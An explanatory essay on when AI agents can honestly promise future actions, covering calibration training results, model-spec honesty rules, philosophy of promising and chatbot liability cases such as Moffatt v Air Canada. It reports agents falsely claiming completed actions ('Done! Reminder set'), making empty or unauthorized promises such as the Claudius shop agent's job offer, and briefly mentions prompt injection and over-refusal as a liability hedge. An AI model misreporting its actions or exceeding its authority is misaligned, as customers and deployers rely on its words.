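On the household tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that answered 5.7% at every step would also have scored 0.054. The improved calibration alone therefore does not show that the agent could tell which attempts were more likely to succeed.

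Discrimination is harder to measure in a long task because an agent's confidence might only track how many steps it has taken. Agents that succeed tend to finish early, so one that is still working at step 40 will probably fail. Ratings that fell with every step would therefore seem to predict failure, even if they reflected nothing else about the agent's progress. To test for this, Hathidara built a baseline that used only the step number. Across all steps, it matched or beat every trained version of the agent at separating successes from failures.

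In the first three steps, the step number is almost useless for predicting success, and the comparison scored an AUROC of 0.50. The trained agents scored between 0.74 and 0.79, up from 0.69 before training. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, training raised the score from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Some of the improvement was therefore real foresight, and it came when an agent would have to decide whether to promise anything. *Last Step Matters* (2026) argues, by contrast, that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks.

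Training mainly helped the agent predict which tasks it could complete. When the agent succeeded at a household task on some attempts and failed on others, training did not help it tell which were which, though it did help in the opening steps of the adventure games. For making promises, knowing which tasks are too hard is the more useful skill because it would let an agent decline a job. It would not help the agent notice that a particular attempt is going badly.

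Training did not make the agent better at household tasks, where it succeeded about one time in five throughout. It is also unclear how far skill at prediction carries over to other work. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to estimate budgets on one kind of task and tested them on another, the models kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the first. Even within the box-pushing puzzles, training raised the accuracy of feasible-or-impossible judgments from 25.5% to about 90%, but the predicted budget ranges contained the true amount only 47% of the time. An assistant that accepts every kind of request would need training on a very wide range of outcomes.

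For many everyday promises, nobody records whether they were kept. A test can show immediately whether code works, but an agent that tells a customer "a colleague will call you today" may never learn whether the colleague called. Deployers could collect this information by keeping a written record of each promise and whether it was kept.

### What a good estimate leaves out

The agent may not be the best source for estimates of its own success. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own tendencies with their behavior on tests for traits such as flattery and discrimination. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting themselves, and their predictions about themselves matched the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. They seemed to be predicting how AI assistants behave in general. If the same is true of success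 at jobs, a deployer might do as well with a separate forecaster built on records of similar jobs. The agent would then only need to consult the forecast before making a commitment.

An estimate of success also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. In the job that pays 10 and costs 30, the party making the calculation bears the costs. But when an agent promises a rent reminder and fails to send it, the user pays the late fee. A company that counts only its own losses might let its agent promise reminders that arrive 80% of the time, which the user would not accept if told the figure. Good calibration also doesn't settle whether it is honest for an agent to make a promise it doubts it can keep.

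The estimate also doesn't cover authority. If a shop allows refunds only within 30 days, an agent that promises one on day 60 could be 99% confident that the payment will go through, and be right, but still lack the authority to promise it. Training on outcomes could make the problem worse, because each unauthorized refund that the payment system processes would count as a success and raise the agent's confidence in the next one.

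A developer could label unauthorized actions as failures during training, but the agent would learn the rules of the shops it trained on. Another shop might allow refunds for 60 days, or change its policy during the sales season. Limits that differ between deployers and change over time are easier to update in a policy or a payment mandate than in the model. The agent would have to check those limits separately, even when it was confident that a refund would go through.

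## The case for treating promises as a matter of honesty

An agent that estimates an 80% chance of delivering on time still has to choose what to tell the customer. It could say "it will be there by noon" or "it should be there by noon" based on the same estimate, but a customer who hears "will" is more likely to stop making other plans. On one view, this choice is a question of honesty, and an agent should be disposed not to give assurances it can't back, whether or not its deployer has described the runtime, set up a record of promises or attached a checker.

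A disposition is attractive because it stays with the model in every deployment, whereas Tang and colleagues' paragraph of facts helps only if a deployer writes it. A model with the right disposition would treat missing information about the runtime as a reason not to promise. The companies that train models are best placed to instil this disposition, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how they want their models to behave.

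### What the developers have written

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks the model to be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". An agent that promises to send an email when it has no email tool misstates its capabilities, and one that falsely reports "Done! Reminder set" misstates its actions. OpenAI also rules out white lies and misleading omissions. If the model can't carry out an instruction, it should say so explicitly and then do whatever else the user asked for.

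One of OpenAI's worked examples resembles the spreadsheet that TechRadar's editor waited for. A user wants every variable in a long file renamed, and the result won't fit in a single reply. OpenAI approves a reply in which the model explains the limit, provides the first part and asks the user to write "continue" for the next. The model can keep this offer because the user's message will start it again. OpenAI adds that it will tell the model about the limit when a developer has changed it, so even this honest reply depends on information from outside the model.

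OpenAI allows pleasantries where they are unlikely to make the user think the model is human. It approves "Talk to you soon!" as a goodbye, though an ordinary chat agent can't start the next conversation. Luna's offer to "come by the studio" fails OpenAI's test because the art vendor could easily have believed it.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Reliability falls under care, a separate value that includes "doing work people can rely on". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A system prompt that doesn't mention whether the model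 will run again creates such a situation.

The change may make little practical difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. A chatbot needs little guidance on promises it plainly cannot keep, such as carrying a parcel upstairs. The difficult cases are promises the agent will probably keep.

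The 2025 text also does not require honesty "whatever the deployment". A developer can override the rule against lying, but only with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a company tells its bot, Fred, to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4, and the model should comply. A florist that asks its agent to sound warm and reassuring has not given it permission to invent delivery dates, but an explicit order to invent them might work unless a higher rule, such as the one against breaking the law, prevents it. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies, but that leaves the deployer responsible for avoiding deception.

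Anthropic relies more on character. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026) reported in January that the company was replacing the document that shapes Claude's behavior with a new "constitution", meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document, and thinks the October update widened the difference. Character should cover promises that no rule-writer thought of, but testers can check a reply against a rule more easily than against a virtue.

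### Whether one may promise what one doubts

The rule "Don't give assurances you can't back" doesn't specify how much backing is enough, and philosophers disagree about this even for people. *The Promising Puzzle* starts from the plausible idea that we should promise only what we rationally believe we will do. But people sincerely promise to spend their lives together, knowing how many such promises fail. They seem insincere if they don't believe they will succeed, and irrational if they do. Searle's condition that the speaker intends the act doesn't help, because one can intend to do something and still doubt that it will happen.

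In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) defend evidentialism, the view that it is irresponsible to promise to do something when the evidence shows a significant chance that you won't do it. They argue that a promise invites someone to rely on it. Suppose a friend with an unreliable car offers to collect you from the station at five. He should promise only to try, so that you know to have another plan. He needn't worry about an earthquake, because it would excuse him even if he had promised outright. Similarly, a delivery agent should take account of a courier that is often late but can ignore the chance that the bridge collapses.

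Beddor's *Moorean Promises* argues that one should promise to do something only if one knows that one will do it. The main evidence is how absurd it sounds to say "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will". Speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese find the equivalents just as odd. Beddor's explanation is that if the speaker knows he will walk the dog, the second half of the sentence is false, and if he doesn't know, he shouldn't have promised. People also treat a lack of knowledge as a good enough reason to refuse to promise. When a Vietnamese negotiator pressed Henry Kissinger in 1973 to promise faster mine clearance, Kissinger replied, "I can't promise what I don't know."

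If Beddor is right, a well-calibrated estimate is not enough to justify a promise. An agent that correctly rates its chance of success at 80% does not know that it will succeed, so it should say something weaker than "I will". A promise made without that knowledge is faulty but still a promise, and the customer can hold somebody to it.

*Promising against the Evidence* (Marušić, 2013) argues for an exception when doing something is up to us, because our reasons for doing it then partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. Its example is a person whose lover is leaving for a war and who considers promising to wait, although people often break such promises. The person making the promise can decide what will happen, while a bystander can only predict it. Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency* develops this contrast at length.

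D'Cruz and Kalef answer that the lover needs some reason to think she will do better than others, such as a plan for staying faithful. Her promise then no longer goes against the evidence, whereas without such a reason she is inviting her partner to rely on something she can't support. They allow that an emergency can justify a promise against the evidence, as when a child won't jump from a burning building unless someone promises to catch her. Marušić's view has some force in love, where a cautious answer can be hurtful, but much less when a customer wants a parcel and would be better served by accurate odds.

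### Whether the exception fits an agent that will not be running

Marušić's exception requires the outcome to be up to the one who promises, so it doesn't cover an agent without a scheduler, however firmly the agent commits. The lover can resist temptation each time it arises, but the agent will have no later chance to resolve anything because nothing will start it.

People are not continuously active either. Someone who promises to wake a friend at six will be asleep until then and may depend on an alarm clock, which she sets before going to bed. An agent can do the same by calling the scheduling tool before its turn ends. It then has evidence to support its promise and doesn't need an exception.

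An agent that a scheduler restarts is a harder case. The later run reads a note about the promise and can act on it or fail to, which looks a little like a person deciding whether to keep her word. But the earlier run can influence the later one only through what it leaves behind, such as the note and the scheduled task. Beyond that, it can only predict whether the later run will keep the promise, and the broken promises in Wei and colleagues' simulated office are a reason for caution in that prediction.

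In the 3:16 AM interview *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić sees something wrong with looking at people as objects of prediction, so he would object to counting how often a person delivers. It is hard to see the same wrong in a shop that does this with its software. Someone who believes models are full agents might disagree, but customers would still want to know how often the software delivers.

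The exception might apply within a single long turn. An agent that says "I'll check all 200 invoices" may have everything it needs and fail only by stopping early, so keeping the promise could depend on persistence, or whatever corresponds to it in a model. Usually the agent can avoid the problem by checking the invoices first and reporting afterwards.

### Five answers to one delivery request

On Thursday afternoon a customer asks a florist's agent, "Can you get a bouquet to my mother by noon tomorrow?" The agent runs only when a customer writes to it. The answers it can honestly give depend on its tools, the courier and the shop's rules.

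| Reply | What the customer learns | When it is warranted |
|---|---|---|
| "I will." | She can stop making other plans | The order and courier booking have gone through, and the courier reliably meets its noon slot |
| "I expect to." | It will probably arrive, but she bears some risk | The booking has gone through, but the courier is sometimes late |
| "I'll try." | There is a serious obstacle, and she needs a backup | The noon slots are full and the agent has joined a waiting list |
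| "I can't, but you can." | She has to act herself | The agent has no booking tool, and the shop's website does take such orders |
| "I need approval first." | Somebody else has yet to decide | The agent can book the delivery but needs a manager to agree to the cost |

Saying "I will" commits a speaker as strongly as saying "I promise". Beddor points out that one can promise to water a neighbor's plants just by saying that one will. The agent needs to know the answer only by the time it replies, so it should make the booking, read the confirmation and then reply. It might do better still to say "I've booked a courier for 11", because it can confirm the booking, while the arrival depends on the courier. The customer can then judge for herself how likely the courier is to arrive on time.

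If the courier misses one noon slot in ten, "I expect to" is more accurate than a promise. In the 2025 version of its document, OpenAI advises expressing uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, but in ordinary words instead of percentages unless the user or developer asks for numbers. A florist might well ask for them, since "nine in ten arrive by noon" is more informative to a customer than "it should be fine". When a human florist says "I expect to", the customer can usually assume he will phone if things go wrong. This agent can't phone, so it should also tell the customer how to track the van.

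"I'll try" sounds modest but can mislead in two ways. If the agent has no booking tool, it will make no attempt, so "I'll try" is as false as "I will". If the tool is working and there are slots left, "I'll try" implies an obstacle that doesn't exist. D'Cruz and Kalef describe a car salesman who takes a deposit on Friday but promises only to try to hold the car until Monday. The only thing that could stop him is his own willingness to sell it to someone else. They call this dishonest, because people say "I'll try" to warn that something hard to avoid might stop them.

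In *What's wrong with promising to try?*, Marušić (2017) takes a stricter view on this point than his critics. He argues that it is always wrong merely to promise to try when the act is entirely up to us, because this makes a choice look like bad luck. He adds that such a promise can unfairly burden the promisee. The florist's customer would have to decide whether to order a second bouquet elsewhere without knowing how likely the first one is to arrive. An agent that has joined a waiting list should therefore tell her when the courier will confirm or release the slots.

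An agent that says "I can't, but you can" needs grounds for both claims. The refusal is false if the agent has a booking tool, and the advice is useless if the website stopped taking next-day orders at noon. An agent that can't place the order can still help choose the flowers and draft the card.

"I need approval first" separates ability from authority, which the other replies conflate. It is honest only if the agent has someone to ask and a way to ask them. "I'll check with the manager and get back to you" would add a promise that this agent can't keep, though it could file a request and ask the customer to write again in an hour. The agent also has to get approval before it makes the commitment, whereas Claudius made its job offer first.

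An agent can also ask for approval too often. OpenAI tells its models to go ahead with steps that a request logically requires and to seek confirmation for steps that go beyond it. The customer has already asked for a delivery, so the agent can contact a courier without asking her, but it should ask before adding a $30 vase.

### Training a model to answer this way

Publishing a standard does not by itself make models follow it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its document and is exploring new training methods to help them learn the five values. It has promised results in later updates.

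Promises are awkward to train on because a person grading a single reply can't see whether the agent kept the promise. "I'll remind you at 9 am" may look more helpful than "I can't send reminders, but your phone can". To reward the right reply, the grader needs to know which tools the agent had and whether it called them.

Tang and colleagues' checker has that information, but using it as a grader would be risky because it sometimes labels honest refusals as empty commitments. Training a model to avoid the checker's flags could therefore discourage some of the replies that this view is meant to encourage. People would first have to correct the wrong labels, or the developer would need a better checker.

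The confidence rewards that Damani and Hathidara tested improve only the confidence number a model states. Customers usually see a sentence instead of that number, so the model must also learn not to say "I will" when it is only 60% confident. An agent could record perfectly calibrated confidence in a field customers never see and still promise noon to every customer, regardless of how likely it is to meet that time.

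### An honest agent can still be wrong about itself

Honesty in the narrow sense means saying what one believes. An agent that mistakenly believes it has an email tool is honest in this sense when it promises to send an email, but the user is no better off than if it had lied. If most empty promises come from mistakes like this, training models not to lie won't prevent them.

Defenders can reply that honesty also requires some care about whether one's statements are true. D'Cruz and Kalef expect people to be on guard against wishful thinking when they believe they can beat the odds. OpenAI's 2025 document applies a similar standard to factual claims, under which a model that lacks confidence should look the matter up, hedge or admit that it can't answer confidently. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay, and OpenAI faults the model for giving an old census figure from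 memory when it could have searched. An agent that quotes a delivery time without checking the courier's slots makes the same mistake.

Before making a promise, an agent can compare it with its list of tools, look up the order, and call the scheduler and read the result. But it usually can't check whether it will run again if nobody has told it. Under Beddor's rule, an agent that doesn't know whether it will run again shouldn't make a promise that depends on it. However, some runtimes do restart their agents, and an agent that follows the rule without being told this will turn down work it could have done. A deployer can prevent this by adding one sentence about restarts to the system prompt.

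Checking can also fail because the source is wrong. An agent that consulted Vendo's faulty notes would have given the journalists a false assurance in good faith.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI's advice takes effect when the model lacks confidence, so overconfident models, like those that Kaddour and colleagues tested, would often not apply it. The habit would have to depend on the kind of sentence instead of on doubt, so that any "I will" about a later act made the agent look for a tool call to back it up. Tang and colleagues' checker applies much the same test, but here the model would run it on itself before replying.

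## The case for binding the deployer to what its agent says

Even a careful agent will sometimes promise a customer something in error, and several courts and commentators think the deployer should bear the resulting loss. A business already answers for what its employees tell customers in the course of their work, even if the employee was wrong and no manager knew. On this view, it should answer for what its agent says in the same way.

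### Why the agent itself cannot owe anything

Only a legal person can owe a legal obligation. A legal person is a human being or an organization, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts and be sued. An AI agent is neither. If it controls a bank account, the money belongs to whoever opened the account. A customer could not serve Claudius, the office shop agent, with court papers or collect money from it.

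UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, takes the same position. The official guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters avoided the word "decision" in the article that gives legal effect to automated acts because it might imply that software has a will of its own.

A legislature could make software a legal person, as legislatures did with companies, but this might leave customers worse off. A business could give each agent a legal identity and an empty account, so a customer with a valid claim against the agent couldn't collect. Unless someone had to fund or insure the agent, personhood would mainly protect the deployer.

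### Rules that decide whose act it was

Attribution is the legal term for treating an automated system's act as a particular person's. In the United States, the main rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without human review. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a human, or with another electronic agent even if no individual knew what the two agents were doing. According to the official comments, the intention a contract needs comes from how people program and use the machine. The drafters mostly had automated ordering systems in mind, but they foresaw programs that might act autonomously and left courts room to adapt the definition.

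The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. Nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute doesn't explain when an action is attributable, so a court has to find the answer in other law.

Article 7 of the UN Model Law, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024, answers that question more directly:

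1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated acts, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not, on its own, a reason to deny attribution.
4. Other law determines the legal consequences.

The guide suggests identifying the person who "uses" a system by looking at factors such as who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. That person doesn't need to have known about the particular act.

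Suppose a florist's agent offers a $60 bouquet for $6. Article 7 attributes the offer to the florist, even if she didn't expect it. Whether she has to sell at that price depends on the law of mistake and on whether her country has adopted the optional Article 8 on unexpected acts. The guide repeatedly separates attribution from liability, though it accepts that attribution is ordinarily a step towards liability.

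A model law is a template that has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL (2026) publishes a table of enactments, where readers can check whether the Model Law applies in a given country. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UN texts, including the UNCITRAL Model Law. Such templates can spread widely. Every Canadian jurisdiction has had a version of UNCITRAL's older model law on electronic commerce since the early 2000s.

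Attribution also doesn't make every promise enforceable. In common-law countries, a promise generally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return. If a free assistant promises a reminder, attribution may make this the deployer's promise, but it usually wouldn't be a contract, just as it wouldn't be if a hotel receptionist promised a passer-by the same favor. Treating agents like employees therefore gives the user no contract claim in many of the everyday cases that Tang and colleagues tested.

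### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law, the body of rules on when one person can bind another, distinguishes between two kinds of authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal (here, the business) has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act as it does. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that it has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

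Suppose a shop tells a clerk to refuse refunds after 30 days, and he promises one on day 60. He has no actual authority to promise it. But the shop put him behind a counter marked "Returns", so a customer who doesn't know about the limit may be able to hold the shop to his promise. The clerk can't create authority merely by claiming to have it.

Software fits these rules imperfectly. A legal agent must consent to act for the principal, and the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. The "electronic agent" in the American statute is not an agent in this legal sense. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and whether a language model has beliefs is disputed. A judge could instead ask what the system prompt allowed, but this test works better for specific instructions like "no refunds after 30 days" than for vague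 ones like "be generous to loyal customers", which it handles badly.

Apparent authority is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on anything in the agent's mind. When a company puts a chatbot in a window labelled "Customer service", customers can reasonably rely on that. It's less clear what they can reasonably expect from it. Most people know roughly what a returns clerk may do, but there is no comparable custom for chatbots. One that sells tickets presumably appears authorized to quote a fare but not to settle a lawsuit. A prominent notice that the chatbot can't make binding offers would make it harder for a customer to defend a belief that it could.

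Customers also have fewer remedies when the agent is an AI. A human agent who claims authority he lacks is usually personally liable to the outsider, because the law treats him as having guaranteed that authority. If an AI agent does the same and the customer can't prove apparent authority, the customer has no agent to sue.

Treating the software as a tool avoids this gap, because whatever a tool produces is its user's own act and no question of authority arises. But it also binds the deployer more tightly than treating the software like an employee does. An employer can escape an employee's promise if no reasonable customer would have thought it authorized. Anyone who takes the tool view needs another way to deal with absurd promises, such as the rules on mistake. UNCITRAL leaves the choice open by stating that Article 7 is not intended to displace agency law.

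### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known case on a chatbot's assurances, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), did not address these questions. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the decision, the chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline didn't accept claims after travel.

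An airline employee also told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98, then a return ticket for C$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days, but the airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the linked page.

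Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims of up to $5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a remarkable submission. In his now famous paraphrase, the airline was in effect claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He considered the chatbot just part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it.

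Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they rely on to their cost. He found that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer;
- the chatbot's information was misleading;
- the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it, having no reason to trust one part of the website more than another;
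- Moffatt lost money as a result, because they would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

He awarded $650.88 in damages. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. (The fares and taxes he listed actually give a difference of $670.88, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

This was not a contract ruling. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made an offer that Moffatt accepted, or that it had authority to make one. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't provide a copy, so he held that it hadn't proved that defense. A company that does provide its terms might have more success.

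The legal basis of a claim affects how much a customer can recover. Damages for misrepresentation put the customer where they would have been if nobody had misled them, while damages for breach of contract put them where they would have been if the company had kept its promise. A customer who was promised a $3,000 payout by a company's chatbot, as in the warranty case in Utah, could claim the $3,000 for breach of contract. If he hadn't yet spent or given up anything because of the promise, he might recover almost nothing for misrepresentation.

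Promises raise a further difficulty because misrepresentation generally covers existing facts. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a refund rule that already existed, whereas "I'll remind you at 9 am" is about the future. A user who missed a payment because no reminder came would have to argue that the promise implied an existing fact, which is that the agent could send reminders. That seems a fair reading when the agent had no way to send them.

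In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, sent five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. Lawyers elsewhere still start from it. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) uses it to introduce the question for South African companies.

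### The defense that the agent acted on its own

California bars one version of this defense. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The law creates no new claim, so a customer must first show that the deployer broke some other rule. Article 10 of the UN Model Law has a similar effect for contracts, since a party can't escape the consequences of breaking a rule solely because it used an automated system.

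German courts reached a similar result in 2026 without a special statute. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a cosmetic clinic whose two directors call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The clinic's chatbot had told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and later gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its developer had trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which made no such claim, and that users know AI makes mistakes.

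On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of these arguments. It held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct, because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. The judges compared the chatbot to a contract-writing program in an earlier case, which also produced its output without a human decision each time. They thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and observed that the clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if customers distrusted it.

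The court found that the clinic had control partly because it had easily stopped the false answers after a complaint. That shows the clinic could correct an error it knew about, which is easier than anticipating one. But the judges added that a question about a surgeon's qualifications was obvious enough for the clinic to prepare for. They did not decide whether the result would be the same if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question.

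Two weeks later, on 28 May, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to subscription scams run by unrelated companies. The court, LG München I (2026), held that these were Google's own statements, since none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies and only Google could influence the system and its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links. The judges answered that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it.

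The Munich judgment is slightly narrower than some headlines about it. The judges accepted that a duty to check a particular statement might arise only after someone complains. They didn't have to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, compares these judgments with others from Frankfurt and Hamburg and finds courts reaching the same conclusion under different statutes. Neither the Hamm nor the Munich ruling is settled law. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and according to ASIS International, Google announced that it would appeal the Munich ruling. Both cases also concern false statements of fact, and both courts ordered the defendants to stop making them, not to keep a promise. The rulings are good evidence that courts reject the autonomy defense, but only indirect evidence of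 how a court would treat a chatbot's job offer or promised refund.

Disputes over actual promises arise. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, June 2026) reported that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too good. A court deciding such a case would have to deal with the questions about authority and contract that Moffatt did not address.

### Why the deployer and not the customer

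The plainest argument is consistency. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling and argue that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them. A company has to honor contracts that its human agent signs in its name. If using software removed that duty, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI even where the AI did the job worse. Schneier and Sanders also object to letting a company stand by its chatbot's words only when that suits it.

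Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* that the law has to adjust because many legal rules depend on what someone intended. An employee who promises a refund while intending that the company never pay it may have committed fraud. A program that produces the same sentence has no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape a rule that requires intent by automating the conversation. Ayres and Balkin propose applying objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability (liability without fault), and holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program responsible.

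Contract law needs less adjustment than fraud law because its standards are already largely objective. A court usually asks what a reasonable person would have understood by the words, not what the speaker privately meant. This makes it easier to treat "I'll refund you" as a promise without settling what, if anything, a language model means by it.

The deployer is also usually in the best position to prevent the loss, because it can apply fixes like those Tang and colleagues tested, while the customer sees only the reply. Making the deployer pay for the loss gives it a reason to apply those fixes. The argument is weaker if the deployer is a small shop renting a chatbot it can barely configure. Article 7 may still attribute the chatbot's acts to the shop, but it doesn't affect any claim the shop has against the supplier.

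### Objections

Liability could drive useful agents off the market. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that companies may find it unprofitable to run AI lawyers or doctors if they are liable for what these say, but are "OK with this outcome". Losing an agent is easier to accept when it gives medical advice than when it is a shop assistant that occasionally gets a delivery date wrong. A deployer can also protect itself by making its agent refuse more, because customers can sue over a false promise but rarely over an unnecessary "I can't do that".

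The same rules can bind consumers. Schneier and Sanders mention a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build personal agents that make purchases, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility for purchases the user doesn't want. Under Article 7, the person who uses the system for a purchase may well be the customer who asked for it. The principle that protects Moffatt against an airline could therefore require another consumer to pay for an unwanted purchase, such as shoes in the wrong size. A court could decide otherwise under the guide's tests of control and benefit, and the user might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

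Deployers may also be able to avoid the rule by contract. Because Article 7 gives priority to the parties' agreement, a company could include a clause that nothing its agent says is binding until an employee confirms it. This seems reasonable between two businesses. In consumer terms of service, which few people read, it would bring back much of the problem the rule was meant to solve, unless consumer law made the clause unenforceable.

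### Whether liability changes what deployers do

According to the argument from incentives, deployers who face liability will make their agents more reliable. The clinic in the Hamm case is the clearest example. It switched its chatbot off as soon as it received the consumer association's warning letter. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from replies. The clinic did this more than a year before the judgment, so the threat of a lawsuit was apparently enough to make it act.

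The fix was also narrow. The clinic had advertised that some of its current or former doctors were specialists, and a filter on the word would block true answers about them. The clinic refused the association's requests to sign an undertaking with a penalty for repeat violations and to pay €260 in costs, which the court later ordered it to pay. It now risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the court's order, which should be a stronger incentive to comply than the original €260.

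In the other cases, it is harder to separate the effect of liability from that of ordinary complaints and bad publicity. A year before it lost, Air Canada had said that it would update its chatbot. Google's summaries of the publishers changed after the publishers complained. Google attributed the change to a machine-learning update, but the Munich court still saw a risk of repetition. The warranty company in Utah paid after a television station called. The car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer more than two years after Moffatt, although a single foreign small-claims decision was unlikely to concern it much.

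These are single cases, chosen because they became disputes, so they can't show how many deployers improved their agents for fear of being sued and how many did nothing. Comparing similar companies under different rules would give better evidence, for instance by testing the same kinds of customer-service agent in California and elsewhere before and after AB 316 took effect. The size of the claims would still matter. Moffatt waited 15 months from the chatbot's answer to the tribunal's decision for an order of $812.02, and few people would do that over a promised reminder that never came.

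## The case for releasing people from some promises made by agents

Binding consumers to what their AI agents do can be unfair when the agents make mistakes. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to reorder dishwasher tablets, and it buys a $700 dishwasher instead.

Some lawyers think the law should release people when their AI agents make promises that can't be kept, and contract law already has several ways to do so. A court may undo a deal if one side knew the other was making a mistake. It won't order anyone to do something impossible or illegal, though it may still order them to pay damages.

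### When a consumer's own agent goes wrong

EU consumer law assumes that a human reads the terms and presses the button. When a consumer's agent buys the wrong product, exceeds a spending limit or obeys a prompt injection (a malicious command planted in material the agent reads), the loss could fall on the consumer, the shop or the company that supplied the agent. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds that the law offers little guidance on which of them bears it.

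Busch helped write one proposed answer, the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, published in May 2025. The institute (ELI) is a private body, so its rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them. The rules normally treat what a "digital assistant" does as the consumer's own act, but Article 22 limits this. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), the consumer isn't responsible for an assistant that deviates from reasonable expectations, for example because it malfunctions or oversteps its task.

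Under that test, the woman would not owe anything for the dishwasher. She would probably have to pay for a more expensive brand of tablets if her usual one had sold out, because people can expect a shopping assistant to make that kind of substitution. Article 6 is meant to catch mistakes earlier. It requires suppliers to let consumers confirm purchases or object to them, or else to let them opt out entirely.

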